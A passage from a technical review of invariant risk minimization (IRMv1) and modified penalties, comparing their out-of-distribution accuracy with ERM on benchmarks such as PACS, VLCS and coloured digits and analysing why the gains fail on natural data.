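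The best weight also depends on how common the shortcut is. When 10% of the training reviews contain a substituted name, $\lambda = 10$ gives the highest OOD accuracy. At 25%, $\lambda = 50$ raises accuracy from ERM's 71.7% to 72.8% and cuts the average drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points. Both classes still react in the expected direction.

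## Results on natural data and against modified penalties

With natural datasets, unlike in the controlled experiments, researchers don't choose how the environments differ or know in advance which features are spurious. IRMv1 has mostly failed to beat ERM on these datasets. Several papers attribute this to the form of the penalty and replace it, and their comparisons help to show why IRMv1 fails.

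### The early benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) so that every method would be tuned in the same way. Each dataset consists of several domains, which serve as environments. The benchmark trains on all but one domain and tests on the one left out. According to Khezeli and colleagues' summary of the results, the leading methods and ERM all performed about equally well with data augmentation.

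Two other studies from 2021 also found little or no improvement over ERM on most natural data. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues collected data with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras. IRMv1 did no better than ERM on most of these datasets. In *IRM—When It Works and When It Doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They moved in steps from synthetic data with a synthetic shortcut to natural data with natural shortcuts, where the improvement over ERM was small.

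Khezeli and colleagues reran ERM and IRMv1 on four DomainBed datasets. Two are natural. PACS shows seven kinds of object as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The other two contain coloured digits and rotated digits. They chose all settings, including $\lambda$, by three rules: accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, accuracy on each training domain when it was left out in turn, and accuracy on data from the test domain. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over the choice of test domain. The last column is for a modified penalty described below.

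| Dataset | Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRMv1 | Gramian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | training domains | 81.1 | 78.6 | 82.6 |
| PACS | left-out training domain | 78.0 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| PACS | test domain | 83.1 | 72.5 | 82.0 |
| VLCS | training domains | 78.8 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| VLCS | left-out training domain | 75.9 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| VLCS | test domain | 78.4 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| Coloured digits | training domains | 51.7 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
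| Coloured digits | left-out training domain | 30.2 | 46.9 | 18.8 |
| Coloured digits | test domain | 52.4 | 69.6 | 54.4 |

IRMv1 scores 0.4 to 10.6 points below ERM in all six rows for natural data. Benchmark averages can hide this. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRMv1 averages 77.8% over all four datasets and ERM 77.6%, but only because IRMv1's 17.2-point gain on coloured digits offsets its losses on the other datasets.

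IRMv1's accuracy on PACS is lowest under the model-selection rule that uses test data, although access to test data should help. This is probably because DomainBed considers only the final model under that rule, whereas the other two rules can pick an earlier checkpoint. An early checkpoint may predate the switch to the full penalty weight, which would make it nearly an ERM model. The restriction to the final model does not hurt ERM, whose accuracy on PACS is highest under the same rule.

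### Penalizing the excess risk itself

The derivation of IRMv1 set aside the excess risk because computing it requires an inner minimization. Under squared error that minimization has a formula, and Khezeli and colleagues apply it at every step. Let $G_e = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]$ be the Gramian matrix of the representation, and $w_e^*$ the best coefficients in environment $e$. Their penalty is

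$$(w - w_e^*)^\top G_e\, (w - w_e^*),$$

which is exactly the excess risk. If $w$ is wrong only along a direction in which $G_e$ has the eigenvalue $\mu$, the squared gradient is $4\mu$ times the excess risk, so at $\mu = 0.01$ it registers 4% of the lost accuracy.

Rescaling the features doesn't change the excess risk, so the reason for fixing the classifier in IRMv1 no longer applies. Khezeli and colleagues instead set $w$ to the least-squares solution for the pooled environments, and they use squared error even for classification.

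This independence of scale also has a drawback. Neither the risk nor the penalty changes when an invertible linear map mixes the features. In the two-input regression example, every invertible linear representation with two features has the same loss, so gradient descent is not driven to discard $X_2$. Using a single feature avoids this problem but makes the penalty weak. The penalty for the ERM predictor is then only 0.0066, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 4,300 for the invariant predictor to have a lower loss than the ERM predictor, compared with 41 for IRMv1.

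On natural data, the Gramian penalty beats IRMv1 in all six rows of the table, by 0.5 to 9.6 points, and beats ERM in three. On coloured digits it does worse than IRMv1 under every selection rule. In the environment where colour reverses, its accuracy is 9.8%, 9.9% and 20.9%, so the network still relies on colour. This suggests that the new penalty recovers accuracy on PACS largely by constraining the network less. The changes to the loss and the classifier could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

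The method clearly succeeds only on the linear test by Aubin and colleagues in which the stable inputs are a hundred times smaller than the spurious ones. There it misclassifies 45%, 35% and 23% of the examples in the three environments, compared with 47%, 52% and 47% for IRMv1. But even the oracle, trained with the spurious inputs shuffled, misclassifies 42%, 50% and 42% in these runs, so its errors can't be due to spurious correlations. Solving for the classifier by formula probably helped by avoiding the slow growth of large weights under gradient descent.

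Khezeli and colleagues also tried to repair IRMv1 by changing only its weight. For each environment they set

$$\lambda_e = \frac{1}{\lambda_0 + \text{smallest eigenvalue of } G_e},$$

where the user chooses $\lambda_0 \geq 0$. Accuracy on rotated digits fell from 95.2% to 64.7%, with a standard error of about 20 points. The one-parameter model suggests a cause. Near zero output $b$, the slope of the IRMv1 penalty is about $2b$. With $\lambda_0 = 0$ the rule divides this by $b^2$, and if the program treats $\lambda_e$ as a constant during each step, the slope becomes $2/b$. The pull towards zero then grows as the output shrinks. This remains a conjecture, but it shows how correcting the penalty's scale could deepen the trap near zero.

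### Absolute values instead of squares

Lai and Wang replace the average of the squared derivatives with the square of their average absolute value. In image processing, total variation based on absolute values removes noise while preserving sharp edges. Lai and Wang hope their change will similarly keep the risk constant over ranges of environments.

Both formulas give 0.34 for the ERM predictor of the two-input example, where the derivatives are $\pm 0.59$. They differ when one environment violates the condition more than the other. With derivatives of 0.8 and 0, the average square is 0.32 and the squared average is 0.16. The new penalty still has zero gradient when all derivatives are zero, so, like IRMv1, it leaves some weight on the spurious feature at any finite $\lambda$.

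The table compares the new penalty with ERM and with a baseline labelled IRM, on averages of ten runs.

| Test data | Measure | ERM | IRM baseline | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | squared error | 0.441 | 0.817 | 0.442 |
| Adult income | accuracy | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Smiling faces | accuracy | 64.0% | 82.5% | 83.5% |

The house-price models train on homes built between 1900 and 1950, with each decade as an environment, and predict prices for homes built after 1950. The IRM baseline has almost twice the error of ERM, and the new penalty only brings the error back to ERM's level. The income models train on two environments, Black men and non-Black women, and the test set adds Black women and non-Black men. The new penalty gains about one point over both alternatives. The standard deviations are 0.2 to 0.3 points, so this small gain is probably real.

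The faces are natural photographs, but Lai and Wang deliberately correlated smiling with gender. The large advantage over ERM on this task is also doubtful, because ERM reaches only 63.8% accuracy on its own training data, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points, whereas the IRM baseline reaches 85.6%. ERM minimizes only training loss, so it should not fit the training data so much worse than IRM. Some of the ERM runs evidently failed to train properly. Lai and Wang also don't explain how they chose $\lambda$, so the methods may not have been tuned equally.

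On purely simulated data, the IRM baseline beats ERM by 11.6 to 23.5 points in six settings. Switching to absolute values adds 0.2 to 1.0 points, which is within the variation between runs.

### Extrapolating to unseen environments

In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) argue that IRMv1 performs worse when its training environments are too similar. They borrow a remedy from V-REx, which relies on the fact that mixing two datasets mixes their risks in the same proportions. A combination of risks with a negative coefficient therefore imitates an environment outside the observed range. For example, doubling the risk of the second environment and subtracting that of the first continues the change from the first to the second.

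This doesn't work for the IRMv1 penalty, because the square of an average is not linear in the data distribution. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square the derivative $g$ of each example first and then average:

$$J_e = \mathbb{E}[g^2].$$

One version of the method adds the variance of $J_e$ across environments to the sum of the $J_e$. The other uses the largest extrapolated combination of the $J_e$. With two environments and a minimum coefficient of $-1$, that combination is twice the larger $J_e$ minus the smaller.

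Squaring before averaging brings back the bias that half-batch products were meant to remove, and makes it as large as it would be with one example per batch. In the two-input example, the sum of $J_e$ over the two environments is 2,000 for the invariant predictor and 221 for ERM. ERM also has the lower risk, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the invariant predictor preferable. Adding the variance of $J_e$ across environments widens the gap.

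The method nevertheless did better than IRMv1 in a linear simulation with five causes and five effects. When the two training environments had noise levels of 0.2 and 1, the worst-case version reduced the mean squared error in the causes' weights from 0.80 to 0.22. The comparison doesn't include ERM, but the errors ERM should achieve can be calculated from the published equations. For noise levels of 0.2 and 0.6, they would be about 0.92 for the causes and 0.04 for the effects. All three methods have larger errors, from 1.01 to 1.42 for the causes and from 0.56 to 0.69 for the effects. So either the code generated data that didn't match the equations, or all three methods ended up further from the correct weights than ERM would.

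The image experiments use a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and give the following accuracies over three seeds.

| Test data | ERM | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 30.9 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| Coloured clothing | 28.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 73.5 |
| PACS, art paintings | 76.7 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| VLCS, one collection | 57.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

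On the natural datasets, neither version clearly improves on IRMv1 or ERM. The new methods' standard deviations on these datasets range from 1.1 to 3.9 points, larger than almost all the differences. The gap between the paper's four-dataset averages, 68.2% for IRMv1 and 48.4% for ERM, again comes from the coloured images. Over PACS and VLCS alone, IRMv1 averages 67.0% and ERM 67.2%.

Yoshida and Slavakis tuned the methods unequally. They fixed $\lambda$ at one million for the coloured images and at 1 for the natural ones, but tried ten values of the extra parameter in each new method. For the coloured images, they chose among these values using data from the test environment. The 3.4-point gain on coloured digits therefore comes from comparing the best of ten settings with a single setting. On natural images, a weight of 1 may be too small to test the IRMv1 penalty at all, since that weight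 made almost no difference in the cows and camels example.

The same study includes two earlier modifications. Lin's Bayesian version, designed to reduce overfitting, reaches 76.3% on PACS and 56.7% on VLCS. A method by Zhang and colleagues, which returns to a two-level problem, reaches 71.3% and 51.2%. Neither beats ERM on either dataset, although the same low weight may have reduced both methods' scores.

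### Purchases as an environment

In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict what online shoppers will buy, treating views, additions to a cart and purchases as separate environments. Their method penalizes the variance of the risks across environments, as V-REx does, and they report that this penalty consistently outperforms two gradient penalties labelled IRM-V1 and IRM-V2.

Khezeli and colleagues use "IRMv2" for their Gramian penalty, but Cai and colleagues attribute the name to a 2020 paper by Ahuja and others that formulates IRM as a game. A ranking of "IRMv1" and "IRMv2" in one paper therefore can't be assumed to apply to methods with the same names in another, and this ranking is weak evidence about the fixed-classifier penalty.

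The study shows that a penalty on differences between environments can help on natural data. Without the variance term, a user's held-out purchase appears among the top ten suggestions 5.7% to 12.2% less often than with the full method. But purchases are also one of the training environments, so the test does not involve a new environment.

On TMall, one of the three shopping sites, the choice of environments mattered more than the variance penalty. The penalty raised the top-ten rate from 13.6% to 15.5%. Dropping the add-to-cart environment, which had only 1,996 events compared with 1.8 million views, raised it further to 19.0%.

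### Why the gains do not carry over

#### Selecting the weight

Khezeli and colleagues used DomainBed to compare three rules for selecting settings. In the coloured-digits environment where colour reverses, IRMv1 has an accuracy of 9.9% when settings are selected on training-domain data, 30.0% with left-out training domains and 63.3% with test-domain data. ERM stays between 9.8% and 12.4%. Whether IRMv1 appears to work on this task therefore depends on the selection rule, although the rule also affects settings other than $\lambda$.

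IRMv1 still performs poorly on PACS and VLCS with the same access to test data. Poor selection may contribute, but it can't be the main cause unless the search included no suitable penalty weight.

#### Environments that differ in other ways

Yoshida and Slavakis adopt an existing distinction between correlation shift and diversity shift. In a correlation shift, features seen in training change their relation to the label, as colour does in the digits task. In a diversity shift, the test data contain features absent from the training data. PACS and VLCS are examples of diversity shift. A network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons may rely on texture, which helps in all three, and then fail on sketches. Because texture was reliable in training, the penalty does not discourage the network from using it.

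Choe and colleagues and Grunenwald and colleagues tested this explanation directly, but only on constructed shortcuts, where the advantage of IRMv1 shrank as the gap between environments shrank. None of the natural-data studies varies the gap within one dataset, for instance by dividing the same photographs into environments in different ways. The explanation fits the PACS results well, but the evidence for it there is indirect.

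#### A penalty that overfitting satisfies

Yoshida and Slavakis prove that a low enough training loss makes the penalty small regardless of which features the network uses. Let $g$ be the derivative of the risk $R$ at $w = 1$, and let $L$ be an upper limit on the curvature of the risk in $w$. Moving $w$ by $g/L$ against the slope lowers the risk by at least $g^2/(2L)$. If the loss is never negative, the risk can't fall by more than its current value, so

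$$g^2 \leq 2LR.$$

If $L = 1$ and the training risk in an environment is 0.01, the penalty in that environment is at most 0.02. The result is presented as a weakness when environments are similar, but the proof does not use similarity, so the result applies whenever the network fits the training data closely.

Yoshida and Slavakis take their evidence of overfitting from coloured digits, where the IRMv1 penalty approached zero over the last 50 epochs while test accuracy stayed below that of their new methods. A small penalty alone doesn't show overfitting, because a truly invariant predictor has one too. Increasing the network from 0.3 million to 11.7 million parameters only changed IRMv1's accuracy from 65.7% to 64.7%, which is within the variation between seeds. Lin, by contrast, found that larger networks did much worse. Yoshida and Slavakis trained for only 500 full-batch steps, which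 may have been too few for memorization.

The bound is more relevant to clean photographs than to digits with a quarter of the labels wrong, since a network can reach a low risk on clean photographs without memorizing errors. But none of these studies reports the training penalty on PACS or VLCS. Overfitting would also bring the penalty near zero, which should leave IRMv1 close to ERM, but on PACS it is 10.6 points below. On house prices, the IRM baseline of Lai and Wang has a training error of 0.566, more than five times that of ERM, so it underfits. In these cases the penalty seems to suppress useful features. One could test this on PACS by changing only the penalty, with the same loss, classifier and selection rule, and measuring the size of the outputs during training.
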